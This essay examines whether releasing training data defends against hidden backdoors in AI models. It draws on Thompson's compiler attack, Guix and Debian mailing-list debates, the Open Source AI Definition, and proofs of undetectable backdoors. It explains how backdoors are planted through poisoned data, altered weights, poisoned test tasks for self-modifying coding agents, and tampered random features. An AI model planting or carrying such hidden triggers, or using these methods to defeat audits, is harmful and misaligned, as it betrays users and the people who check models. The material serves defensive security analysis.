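# Training data release as a defense against hidden model backdoors: the trusting-trust argument

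## How a compiler can hide a backdoor, and what corresponds to it in a trained model

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine what the model does. A computer sets the weights by processing a large body of text or images, called the training data. Many developers publish their weights so that anyone can download and run the model, but far fewer publish the training data and the code that turned the data into weights. Some free software developers and security researchers consider that omission a security problem because they worry about backdoors. A backdoor is behavior that someone has deliberately implanted in a model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs for everyone except the employees of one bank.

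The argument borrows from conventional software. Releasing a model's weights without its training data is like releasing a program as machine code without its source code. Whether publishing the data and training code would help depends on whether the weights were actually produced from them, and whether the data and code are free of implants. Security researchers asked both questions about compilers long before anyone asked them about AI.

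### Thompson's attack

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A compiler translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer executes. Few people read binaries. A compiler is itself a program with source code, and its developers usually compile each new version with the previous one.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed what can go wrong in that loop. He built up the attack in three stages, and the first two look like harmless puzzles.

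Thompson began with an exercise that students did for fun, which was to write a program whose only output is an exact copy of its own source code. The usual trick is to store most of the program's text inside the program as data and then print it twice, once as data and once as code. Thompson later relies on two facts about such programs. Another program can write them, and they can contain any amount of extra text, which they copy along with everything else, including a comment in his example.

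Thompson next showed how a compiler written in the language it compiles can carry information that is missing from its source. In C, the characters `\n` inside a piece of text stand for a line break. The C compiler's source handles them with what is in effect a circular rule, which is to output the code for `\n` whenever `\n` appears. The number for a line break is nowhere in that source. It is in the existing compiler's binary, which puts it into the next binary. If a programmer wants to add `\v` for a vertical tab, the same kind of rule fails at first, because the existing binary has no number for `\v` and rejects the source. The programmer therefore writes the number 11 into the source, compiles once, and installs the result as the official compiler. The circular rule can then replace the 11 in the source. Every later compiler gets the 11 from its predecessor, though no source file mentions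 it. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

The last stage replaces the number 11 with malicious code. Thompson added a rule to the compiler that recognized the source code of the Unix `login` program and produced a `login` that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this rule at once, so he added a second one, which recognized the source code of the compiler itself and used the self-reproducing technique to insert both rules into the new compiler binary. He compiled the modified source once, installed the binary, and deleted both rules from the source.

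An administrator who later suspects `login` reads its source and finds nothing. When she recompiles it, the installed compiler puts the secret password back. She then suspects the compiler, reads its source line by line and finds nothing there either. She recompiles it with the only compiler she has, and the new binary contains both rules again. Publishing the source would not, on its own, have exposed the backdoor, because the backdoor is only in the binaries.

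According to David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Thompson actually tried the compiler out on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. The compiler also altered the disassembler, which a suspicious colleague would have used to inspect the binary. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described a self-maintaining trap door in a compiler ten years earlier, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force.

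The attack works only while its patterns match the compiler's source, so a large enough rewrite of that source could end it without anyone noticing. Wheeler thought this was a poor defense, since an attacker can plant several narrow patterns and needs only one to survive. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoided the weakness by tampering with `strip` instead of the compiler. `strip` is a small utility that removes superfluous information from finished binaries and never touches source code. The Linux distribution NixOS builds itself from roughly twenty ready-made programs, including `strip`. One doctored copy of `strip` in that set implanted its payload into each later `strip`, all of them compiled from unmodified source, and into nearly everything else. Of the 3,791 programs on the finished installer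 that the team could start from the command line, 3,790 printed "You've been pwned!" and then ran normally. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe skips `strip`. The installer passed all of the distribution's own functional tests.

### Two remedies and what they need

Reproducible builds let a user check whether a downloaded binary came from a given source. Under the standard definition, in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate a bit-by-bit identical copy of the result. The developer publishes the binary with a record of the environment, such as the tool and library versions and the build settings. An outsider sets up the same environment, compiles the same source and compares the two files, usually by cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the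 file does.

This requires deterministic compilation, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. Ordinary build processes fail to do this surprisingly often. GNU Guix's *Reproducible builds*, from the developers of a free software distribution, gives timestamps as the most prominent example. A build script writes the current time into the binary, so builds run at different times differ. Guix isolates each build from the host machine, which removes many such differences, and gives users a command that compares their own builds with those of one or more suppliers. The remaining differences have to be fixed one project at a time.

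That work is well advanced. In May 2026 the release team of Debian, another large distribution, began blocking new packages that fail to reproduce and existing packages that regress (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Gevers (2026) conceded in *Re: bits from the release team* that there would be exceptions. There may not be many, since Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98 percent of packages already reproduced.

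A reproducible build catches a binary that someone swapped or altered after compilation, but it doesn't catch Thompson's attack. If every rebuilder starts from the same doctored compiler, they all get the same doctored binary, and the fingerprints match.

Diverse double-compiling gets around this by bringing in a second compiler. Henry Spencer sketched the idea in a short posting in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out and proved it. The simplest case is a compiler that its developers compile with itself. Call the suspect binary A and its published source s, and let T be an unrelated compiler. Write c(s, X) for the binary that comes out when compiler X compiles s. The procedure is then:

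1. Compile s with A and see whether the result is A again. This is only a control, to catch stray timestamps and the like. A compiler with Thompson's rules in it passes easily.
2. Compile s with T, which gives c(s, T).
3. Compile s once more, this time using c(s, T) as the compiler. The result is c(s, c(s, T)).
4. Compare that result with A, bit for bit.

Two different compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source, so c(s, T) will look nothing like A. But it should behave as s specifies, just as an A without a backdoor would. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its output is another binary. Two faithful versions of the same compiler, given the same source, must therefore produce identical binaries. If A contains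 Thompson's two rules, the final result will lack them and won't match A.

The procedure depends on conditions that are not always easy to meet. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic. T must support the language in which s is written, including any nonstandard extensions that s uses. T must also contain nothing that would interfere with this compilation, which in practice means that the attacker did not subvert it in the same way. T can be slow and limited, and can even be malicious in ways that do not affect the result. The machine, the tools and the comparison program must be trustworthy too. If all these conditions hold, a match proves that A corresponds to s. When the results differ, that proves only that some assumption failed, and the cause may be innocent. Wheeler ran the procedure on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler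 with a deliberate corruption in it.

The NixOS attack exploits the requirement about surroundings. Malka and colleagues point out that diverse double-compiling varies the compiler but uses the same `strip`, so the doctored tool affects both builds in the same way and the comparison misses it. Reproducible builds similarly fail because a rebuild from the same starter kit reproduces the implant exactly. Wheeler's proof still holds because it assumes such tools have not been tampered with, but that assumption covers a lot of software. The Bootstrappable Builds project instead shrinks the starter kit. Guix has cut its kit to a few hundred bytes and builds the rest of its toolchain from readable source.

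Thompson's lecture is therefore an awkward text to cite in favor of publishing source code, because he showed that clean source proves very little about a binary. The later work adds that every remedy still starts with the source, since without s the second compiler has nothing to compile.

### How training works, and how a backdoor gets in

A neural network, the usual form of an AI model today, is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has many billions of them. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person, starting from random values. For a language model, the program typically feeds in a passage of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more passages until the predictions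 become good. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of selected examples, to make it follow instructions or decline certain requests.

A model's weights depend not only on the training data but also on the rest of the pipeline that turns data into weights, which includes the code and its settings, the order of the data, the software libraries and the hardware. They also depend on the random seed, the starting value from which the computer generates all the random choices in training.

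Training data shape a model's weights, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the model. Implanting behavior by adding or changing training data is usually called poisoning. In the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the term also covers tampering with the training process itself. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that pair a rare phrase with the unwanted behavior, and the model learns the pairing during ordinary training. According to the same glossary, the trigger has to be rare in normal use because a common one would degrade the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious. Wheeler had similarly observed that a compiler backdoor is more likely to be discovered if its trigger fires at the wrong moment.

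### From compilers to models

The comparison between training and compiling predates the current worry about backdoors. Andrej Karpathy (2017), in *Software 2.0*, proposed that neural networks are a new kind of software whose source code is mostly the dataset, and that training "compiles the dataset into the binary". He wrote little about what plays the part of the compiler, and for Thompson's attack that is the part that matters. With the gap filled in, the comparison looks like this:

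| Conventional software | Trained model |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data and training code |
| Compilation | Training |
| Binary | Weights |
| Compiler and other build tools | Software libraries, hardware, and models that generate training data |

Parts of the analogy fit well. Weights without training data resemble a binary without source because users can run and even modify either one with no record of what went into it. A doctored numerical library could in principle affect the weights even if the data and training code were clean, much as `strip` affected the programs on NixOS.

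Other parts of the analogy fit badly. A compiler follows fixed rules, and a programmer can often trace a given instruction back to the line that caused it. Training is a statistical process in which each passage changes the weights slightly, and the weights don't record which passage caused which change. Repeated runs on the same data may also produce different weights, which complicates any bit-for-bit comparison.

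Thompson's administrator could read her compiler's source code, but the training data of a large language model, which corresponds to that source, may run to trillions of words. Reading a single trillion at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 7,600 years. Karpathy warned in 2017 that datasets with millions of entries are very hard to examine, and those are small by current standards.

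A backdoor is also harder to find in a model's weights than in a compiled binary. Thompson's backdoor consisted of machine instructions, which a skilled person with an uncompromised disassembler could find. The main contrast in *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025), which applies Thompson's lecture to AI models that write code, is that an analyst can read the logic of a compare-and-jump sequence in a binary, while the equivalent condition in a model is spread across matrices of weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from a similar contrast that the risk will remain until researchers can fully reverse-engineer neural networks.

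The backdoor in the original attack also reproduced itself. A backdoor in a library or a chip has no close equivalent, because the models it helps to train do not normally produce the next version of that library or chip. A model that writes training data for other models comes closer. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects such as software updates. They discarded every paraphrase that a second model judged unfaithful or that contained a telltale word, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. That copy named dolphins as its favorite animal about 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral paraphraser's output. The effect was nearly as large when the sentences to be paraphrased insulted dolphins.

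So a trait can pass from one model to the next through text that looks clean, roughly as the number 11 passed from compiler to compiler. But only two of the five animals they tried showed a strong effect, and both models were copies of the same one. A fondness for dolphins is also not a backdoor, since it has no trigger. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this kind of transfer to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

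Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, took the loop more literally. They studied coding agents (programs built around a language model) that rewrite their own instructions and tools after scoring themselves on a set of test tasks. By poisoning only the test tasks, they got later versions of one agent to write code that skips a standard security check on web connections. The behavior often persisted after further rounds on clean tasks. Unlike Thompson's attack, this one did not always work. It succeeded on another agent only after the researchers changed one of that agent's internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done. The underlying model's weights never changed in these experiments, so the results concern the software around a model more than the model itself.

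### The correspondence check and the content check

Wheeler notes that his method can show that a binary matches its source, but not that the source is free of malicious code, so somebody still has to review the source. The same division applies to models, where the released source is the training data plus as much of the pipeline as the developer publishes. A correspondence check tests whether the released source produced the weights in question. A content check tests whether the released source contains anything that would implant a backdoor. Two invented cases show how either check can fail while the other passes.

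Suppose a company trains a coding model on carefully cleaned data and publishes all of it together with the training code. The night before release, an employee fine-tunes the finished weights for another hour on a few hundred private examples, in which any request that mentions a certain bank gets code with the password check left out. The employee then uploads the altered weights in place of the originals. Outside reviewers could read all the published data without finding the backdoor, because the examples that created it are not there. A check of whether the published data and code produced the released weights would fail, if anyone has a workable one. This is the closest parallel to Thompson's `login`, where the source code was clean but the compiled program contained a backdoor.

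Suppose a second company has honest staff but takes its data from the public web, where an outsider has planted three hundred forum posts that pair an odd phrase with code that copies the user's files to a remote server. The company trains on the posts without noticing them, then publishes the data, the code, the random seed and everything else. A university with enough computers repeats the whole run and gets exactly the same weights. The correspondence check passes, but the university's copy of the model contains the same backdoor. To catch it from the release, someone would have to find the three hundred posts among billions of documents without knowing the phrase.

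## The argument for releasing training data in Guix, Debian and the Open Source Initiative

Free software distributions normally compile their packages from source code. But some programs need a trained model, and the model's developers have often published only the weights. Distribution developers have had to decide whether to ship such weights, and much of the security argument for releasing training data comes from their mailing lists.

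### The exchange on the Guix list

In April 2023, participants on the Guix mailing list were discussing guidelines for packaging trained models. Nathan Dehnel (2023), in *Guidelines for pre-trained ML model weight binaries*, wrote that he was uncomfortable with including models whose training data was unavailable, because someone could have hidden a backdoor in them. He linked to a magazine article about a 2022 proof that certain backdoors are undetectable.

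Simon Tournier, another participant, answered the same day. He agreed that whoever trains a model can bias it, but thought users would have to trust the trainer, much as biologists trust the people who assembled the reference human genome, despite its errors. He thought retraining was the wrong remedy because it takes a great deal of expertise, and he didn't see how anyone would tell a deliberate bias from a mistake by the original developers or by the people repeating their work. He hoped that machine learning researchers would standardize formal methods for verifying that training had not been biased.

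Dehnel asked which formal methods he meant, since according to the article a backdoor could stay hidden even from someone with the full description of the model. He also compared the situation to the 1980s, when free software users had source code but no practical way to show that a binary came from it, so part of the benefit of having the source was theoretical for years. Reproducible builds were difficult but always possible. He thought that ceasing to ask for training data because retraining is hard today would be "pre-emptively compromising one's principles".

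Tournier explained his position more fully on April 11. He wrote that an identical rebuild protects against Thompson's attack but does not remove many other flaws. His example was Pillow, a Python image library that compiled to the same binary every time, with the same security hole in every copy until somebody wrote a patch. He argued that repeating a training run bit for bit would likewise repeat any bias in the data, and that only human expertise protects against that. He could not see what anyone should conclude if the repeat did not match, and in most cases, he added, nobody in the project could afford the retraining. Guix already made exceptions of this sort, such as one for a Haskell compiler that it did not build up from source. He concluded that the project should check a model's license and otherwise package the weights like any other data.

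Dehnel wondered whether volunteers could share the work. A participant called Csepp replied that this would require distributed builds, and that Guix could not even use remote graphics processors. The discussion resumed briefly in September and ended without a decision.

Tournier was right that a successful correspondence check doesn't examine what the data contains, but that doesn't mean a distribution can do without the data. He relied on human expertise, and experts need something to inspect. Whoever patched Pillow, for example, had its source code.

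### The argument in premises

Dehnel's messages, together with later ones from Debian developers, amount to roughly this argument:

1. Someone who controls a model's training, or even a small part of its training data, can implant a backdoor that ordinary use does not reveal.
2. Nobody can reliably find such a backdoor from the weights alone.
3. Given the training data and the rest of the pipeline, outsiders can establish that the published weights came from them, or can train weights of their own and use those instead.
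4. Given the training data, outsiders can find an implant that the data contain.
5. Nobody should ship or rely on software that may contain a backdoor when its developer has withheld the means of checking.

Conclusion: developers should release the training data and pipeline along with the weights, and distributions should turn away weights that come without them.

Premises 1 and 2 alone support the much bleaker conclusion that nobody should trust weights trained by anyone else, even if the training data is published. The case for release depends on premises 3 and 4, which people on the lists discussed far less than the danger.

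The argument also depends a good deal on how strongly one reads premise 2. Dehnel had a mathematical proof in mind, and if finding a backdoor in the weights is impossible, even a small chance of finding it in the data is an improvement. If it is only difficult, someone would have to show that searching trillions of words is more promising than examining the weights, and the answer could differ from one kind of backdoor to another.

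Premise 5 is a judgment about who should bear the risk. Someone could accept the earlier premises and still ship a model without its data because the model is useful and a backdoor seems unlikely, which was close to Tournier's view.

### Dehnel's dilemma

Dehnel thought published data would help even if Guix never retrained anything. In his message of April 11, he argued that either the released training information does not produce the backdoor, "so there's no problem", or it does, and some expert will look at it, think "wait, that's not right" and raise the alarm. The expert need not be involved with Guix, which would eventually hear about the discovery, as it does with ordinary security holes.

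If the data do not produce the backdoor, there is no problem for someone who trains a new model on them and uses that model. But almost everyone runs the published weights, because retraining costs too much. If someone added a backdoor to those weights after training, as Thompson altered his compiler's binary, everyone who runs them has the backdoor even if the data are clean. Dehnel agreed that bit-for-bit reproducibility is not a complete solution, yet this part of his argument needs it, or at least some other workable way to check that the weights came from the data. Without such a check, clean data could even do harm by reassuring people about weights that the data did not produce.

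If the data do produce the backdoor, the value of releasing them depends on how easy the planted examples are to find. Dehnel's comparison with ordinary security holes is partly right, because only one person has to find the examples for every user of the model to benefit. But the hole in Pillow was an accident, whereas a person who plants a backdoor will try to make the examples look ordinary. Even an expert who reads them may not notice anything wrong, as with the paraphrases that passed on a fondness for dolphins.

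The dilemma shows that publishing the training data constrains an attacker, but not that it makes a model safe. Anyone can search the published data for an implant, and an implant added afterwards creates a mismatch between the data and the weights that a correspondence check could in principle detect. An attacker who publishes only the weights faces neither risk.

### The Open Source AI Definition

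The Open Source Initiative maintains the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for whether software counts as open source. In October 2024 it issued a counterpart for AI, which requires developers to release the weights and the complete training code. For the data, it requires "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may freely redistribute. They must state where to get data that anyone can inspect online, and data that anyone can obtain or buy. For data they cannot share, such as patient records, they need only provide a description detailed enough for, say, a hospital to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

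As a security rule, this leaves a gap. A second hospital that follows the description will get a model free of anything planted in the first hospital's records. But the two models' weights will differ even if neither has a backdoor, so comparing them is almost useless for detecting one in the first model. Outsiders also cannot search the original records. Both the correspondence check and the content check therefore fail for the unshareable data, which is where an insider would hide poisoned examples.

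Data that a developer only links to can also disappear. In the post *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Open Source Initiative mentioned that the Pile, a large public text collection used to train the Pythia models, went offline after a copyright complaint. The Initiative gave this as a reason not to require the datasets themselves. For security, it is a reason to require them, because a check that was possible on the day of release may be impossible a year later unless somebody kept a copy.

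A thread on the Initiative's forum, *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, discussed the first release candidate of the definition. The opening poster, a certified security professional for over twenty years, went through a draft list of the top risks in language model applications from the security group OWASP. The poster argued that missing training data enabled or worsened all eleven. Some of these claims are weak. For example, an attacker can run up a company's bill by flooding its model with requests, regardless of what data the model was trained on.

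The poster listed backdoors first and gave the example of a customer service model that cancels a debt when it receives a particular input. The poster wrote that nobody can detect and prevent all such attacks without the datasets. That is true, but having the datasets doesn't guarantee catching every attack either.

The poster made a better point about who publishes models. Businesses can deploy weights from Meta or Mistral with some confidence because those companies have reputations to protect and regulators to answer to, and because so many people use their models that some problems would be noticed. Models from unknown developers lack these safeguards, and much open source software comes from such developers. The case for demanding training data is therefore strongest for obscure models. Reputation offers less protection when an outsider poisons web pages that a reputable company later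 collects, since the company may not know.

Mo Zhou, a Debian developer with experience in AI security research, wrote in the thread, "No data, no trust. No data, no security." He gave a different example, a language model that adds an advertisement to every reply, even when the user has only typed "hi". He argued that a user of ordinary free software could delete the offending code and recompile, but a user of a model released without its training data can only hope that the company removes the advertisements.

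Users could notice an advertisement in every reply without the training data. Zhou complained that they could not remove it, and removal is a separate benefit from detection. Finding a poisoned document helps everyone and takes only some reading, but removing its effect at the root means retraining without it. Data is also necessary for trust under Zhou's slogan. That is much easier to defend than the claim that data is close to sufficient, which would have followed from Dehnel's dilemma.

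Zhou repeated the slogan on a Debian list on October 26 and asked whether Debian needed its own vote. Another developer, who signed as Jonathan, replied that the definition's allowance for unshareable data was highly problematic. He asked who decides what is unshareable and how much of it is acceptable.

Two weeks later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the finished definition "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). He objected that it allowed secret training data, although for a neural network "the training data is the source code". He did not mention backdoors. He granted that the Initiative had a point about medical data, but proposed calling models trained on such data "open weights" rather than open source. Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, answered in the comments that the definition did not permit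 secrecy, since developers had to release all the data they legally could. He asked whether Schneier's readers wanted open source AI built on medical data at all.

In its official reply, the Initiative first rejects the comparison with source code. People write the Linux kernel and can rebuild it reliably, whereas a language model acquires its behavior in training, which even its creators find hard to repeat. This describes the difference fairly but doesn't settle the security question, because the data may still contain the examples that planted a backdoor even if nobody can reliably rebuild the weights from it.

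The Open Source Initiative told critics who wanted full reproducibility that its definition "doesn't mandate full reproducibility and transparency but enables them". Ordinary open source works the same way, since the Open Source Definition never required reproducible builds and a separate effort added them later. The reply holds only for a model trained entirely on data that anyone can still download, because outsiders need all the data to attempt a rerun and volunteers can't supply closed records later.

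Another post, the Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums*, uses the text editor Emacs as its comparison. People could build Emacs on Solaris or Mac OS only with proprietary libraries or a proprietary compiler, yet everyone still called it open source. The example shows that open source software has long relied on closed parts. It is an unfortunate example for anyone worried about Thompson's attack, because he put his backdoor in a compiler that outsiders could not inspect. The same post suggests that a large organization could insist on auditing a supplier's full dataset, including the parts that cannot be shared. This would be a real check of the content, but only customers with enough bargaining power could demand it.

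In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Maffulli could imagine someone retraining a model to fix a security problem if every other fix cost more, but he did not expect anyone to retrain models routinely, the way Debian rebuilds packages. If he is right, most users will never run a correspondence check themselves, but they might still benefit if one university or company ran one and published the result. The definition was still at version 1.0 in December 2025, when the Open Source Initiative (2025) summarized its data rule as the actual training dataset "when legally possible".

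### Debian's proposal and its withdrawal

Zhou brought the question to Debian in April 2025. Under his proposal, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model released without its original training data or training program would not have satisfied the Debian Free Software Guidelines. It therefore could not have entered "main", the section of the archive that Debian reserves for free software. Eight developers seconded the proposal. In an appendix to the proposal, Zhou conceded that almost no useful existing model would qualify.

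One of the five reasons in the rationale that Debian published concerns the security of model repairs. Zhou argued that without the training data, a distributor can fix a model only by replacing the old file with a new one, and only the original author can understand the change. He did not mention hidden backdoors, but his point bears on them because an update that nobody else can understand is a convenient way to deliver a backdoor to people who had good reason to trust the previous version.

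Zhou also argued that nobody can reproduce a model without its data, and he counted a model as reproduced when the new one had "very similar or identical" performance or behavior. This standard is too loose to test for backdoors, because a model with a backdoor and one without could count as reproductions of each other as long as nobody supplied the trigger.

Thorsten Glaser drafted a stricter alternative, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (Glaser, 2025), which called for everything used in training to be available for audit and all the training software to be in Debian itself. Debian would then either train the model while building the package or rely on a separate effort that repeated the training and got the same model. The two models would not have to match bit for bit, provided experts found no functional difference. Glaser compared this to two encodings of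 one machine instruction. An expert can confirm that the encodings are equivalent by looking them up. Comparing two sets of weights is harder, because experts would have to rule out differences on inputs that nobody has thought of trying, such as a backdoor trigger. Training during the package build avoids this problem, because Debian would ship the weights it made itself and would not need to compare them with others.

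The backdoor argument came from Matthias Urlichs, one of the developers who had seconded Zhou. Urlichs (2025), in *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, observed that Debian's build machines could not reproduce a large network, so users mostly had to trust that the publisher had built it as documented. He saw no practical problem with that for a backgammon program, or for software that recognizes printed text, since a person checks the result in any serious use. But he asked how he could be sure that a language model for home automation had no "Open Sesame" backdoor that would unlock the back door of his house.

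His examples suggest demanding more evidence about a model the more it can do without a person checking, a rule that neither side proposed. Debian's own history fits this rule. According to *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)* (Pappacoda, 2025), Debian has shipped GNU Backgammon with its neural network weights since 2001, and nobody cared about the weights for more than twenty years.

A backdoor is a greater security risk in a model that writes programs than in one that plays backgammon. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, an editor who posts as jzb (2025), in *Back to basics*, suggested that someone could build a model to insert security holes into the code it wrote, or calls to malicious modules with plausible names. A reader replied that attackers did not need a backdoor for this, because language models in one study had invented around a fifth of the packages they referred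 to, and an attacker could register the invented names.

Russ Allbery, another Debian developer, replied to Urlichs that researchers already knew of the attack, and cited the same 2022 proof behind Dehnel's first message. He thought Debian could get "some protection" by retraining a model from its data and shipping the result instead of the publisher's weights. This would address the weakness in Dehnel's dilemma, because users would no longer be running the publisher's file. Allbery saw two difficulties. Debian would have to be able to build a good model, which is harder than verifying one. He also would not assume that the data were clean, since someone could hide examples in them, especially in a very large collection, that would cause Debian to train a backdoor into its own weights.

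Zhou withdrew the proposal on May 8, before any vote. His announcement, as quoted in a reply by a developer named Branden, said that the community was "underprepared to vote on this" and that people with other views had not had enough time to write alternatives. Allbery agreed with the decision, saying that he and others had not thought the matter through as thoroughly as they had believed.

A week later Allbery set out his fullest version of the security case. He wrote that finding a backdoor will not be easy, as it never is in source code, but that having the training data at least makes it possible. People would build tools to search the data, quite possibly with machine learning, and could then rebuild smaller models without the offending data. Without the training data, the search becomes a kind of reverse engineering, which he called "a far harder problem". He also thought the motives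 for tampering were plain, since a company that gives away a language model has a financial reason to make it speak well of the company's products, or of products whose makers have paid.

This is a better argument than Dehnel's dilemma because it requires only that people be more likely to find the implant with the data than without, not that an expert will spot it. Still, the data can help only if the implant is in them, and Allbery offered no evidence that searching the data is easier than examining the weights. He may have been generalizing from ordinary programs, whose source code is much easier to read than their binaries. Any one page of training data is easy to read, but there are far too many pages for people to read them all.

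In the same thread, Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist and Debian developer, wrote that having the training data is better than not having it, even where Debian could never afford to retrain the model, and that Debian should debate how much to require. He was discussing the modification of models, but his distinction between what is better to have and what to require also applies to the security argument. Allbery's comparison supports the claim that having the data is better. To justify banning every model without its data, Debian would also have to judge that the added chance of finding a backdoor is worth losing nearly every useful model.

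Debian had still not settled the question that November, when Pappacoda presented it at a free software conference. Language models were too large for Debian to retrain, he said, but many other models are much smaller. One project had trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, in under two hours, but GPT-2's original dataset was 40 gigabytes, forty times the size of Debian's largest package.

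In August 2026 Debian's developers voted on whether contributors may use AI in their work for the project. The winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits such use, and leaves contributors responsible for what they submit. It contains no rule on whether Debian may ship a model without its training data.

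## Proofs about which backdoors can be detected or recovered

Dehnel and Allbery both argued for releasing training data, citing a 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable. The proof supports their concern about weights. It gives less support to releasing the data, because its strongest version holds even when the person looking for the backdoor has the training data. Later proofs cover more kinds of model, and one from October 2026 favors defenders. How much the data can reveal depends largely on how the backdoor entered the model.

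### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on old applications, but that won't reveal a backdoor that approves any application whose last few digits follow a secret pattern. The company could sell the pattern to applicants.

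The definition starts with an honest training procedure, Train, which turns data into a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". A backdoor consists of two more procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor also turns data into a classifier, but it returns a secret key as well. Activate uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish classifiers produced by Train from those produced by Backdoor.

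A test is any procedure that examines a classifier and outputs "honest" or "backdoored". Its advantage is the probability that it outputs "backdoored" for a classifier from Backdoor, minus the probability that it does so for one from Train. If a coin toss decides which kind of classifier an auditor receives, a test with advantage a is right with probability (1 + a)/2, so an advantage of 0 is no better than guessing and an advantage of 1 means the test is always right. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, which is roughly the size of the secret. The backdoor is undetectable only if, as n grows, the advantage of every efficient test shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and one over every other power of n.

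A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it is undetectable by tests that can only query the classifier. It is white-box undetectable if it is undetectable even by tests that receive the classifier's full description, which for a neural network includes every weight and connection. White-box undetectability is the relevant property for published weights.

The definition always compares the backdoored classifiers with those produced by a particular honest training procedure, so a proof has limited practical interest if nobody trains models that way.

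### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simple backdoor that an attacker can add to any network. If the input is a list of a million positive and negative numbers, for example, the attacker divides them into n = 2,048 groups of about 488 and picks a secret string of 2,048 bits. An extra circuit in the network computes whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and compares the result with the corresponding secret bit. If all 2,048 results match, the sign of one designated number determines the output, replacing the network's ordinary calculation. Otherwise the network behaves as before.

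A randomly chosen secret string matches any given input with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, or about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶. Someone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group, and can set the answer with one more flip. These flips change at most 2,049 of the million numbers, about 0.2 percent, and leave their magnitudes unchanged.

This version has two flaws. Anyone who inspects the network can see the extra circuit, and anyone who reads the secret string out of it can use the backdoor too. The full construction fixes the second flaw with digital signatures. Signing a message requires a private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The altered network treats part of each input as a message containing the desired answer and another part as a signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the network gives that answer.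 The network contains only the public key, so reading it does not let anyone else use the backdoor.

An auditor who can only query this network would have to forge a signature to see it misbehave. The proof of black-box undetectability assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of cryptography also requires. Even an auditor who has the weights cannot find an input on which the altered network and the original give different outputs.

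Someone who inspects the model's weights may well notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They show that one type of checker fits into four layers and might look natural inside a large network, but they don't prove that it would. Their theorem rules out establishing that a model has no backdoor by testing its behavior, however long the testing lasts.

The attacker adds this backdoor to a finished network, so the training data contain no sign of it. A correspondence check would expose it, because training with the published data and code would not produce a signature checker.

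### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a 2007 method for training a classifier with a single hidden layer. Each input x is a list of d numbers. The trainer draws m random lists g₁ to gₘ from a normal distribution, along with m random offsets b₁ to bₘ, and keeps them fixed. Feature i is cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where gᵢ·x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The training data determine only each feature's weight in a final sum. The classifier outputs "approve" if the sum is positive and "refuse" if negative.

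The attacker follows this procedure on the prescribed data, except when drawing the random lists. She first picks a secret key k, a list of d numbers that are mostly zero. She then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k falls extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle inside every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns. Half a turn changes a cosine to its negative, so every feature changes sign, and so does the final sum, which turns a refusal into an approval. With inputs of 10,000 numbers, the theorem allows a key that alters only 100 of them.

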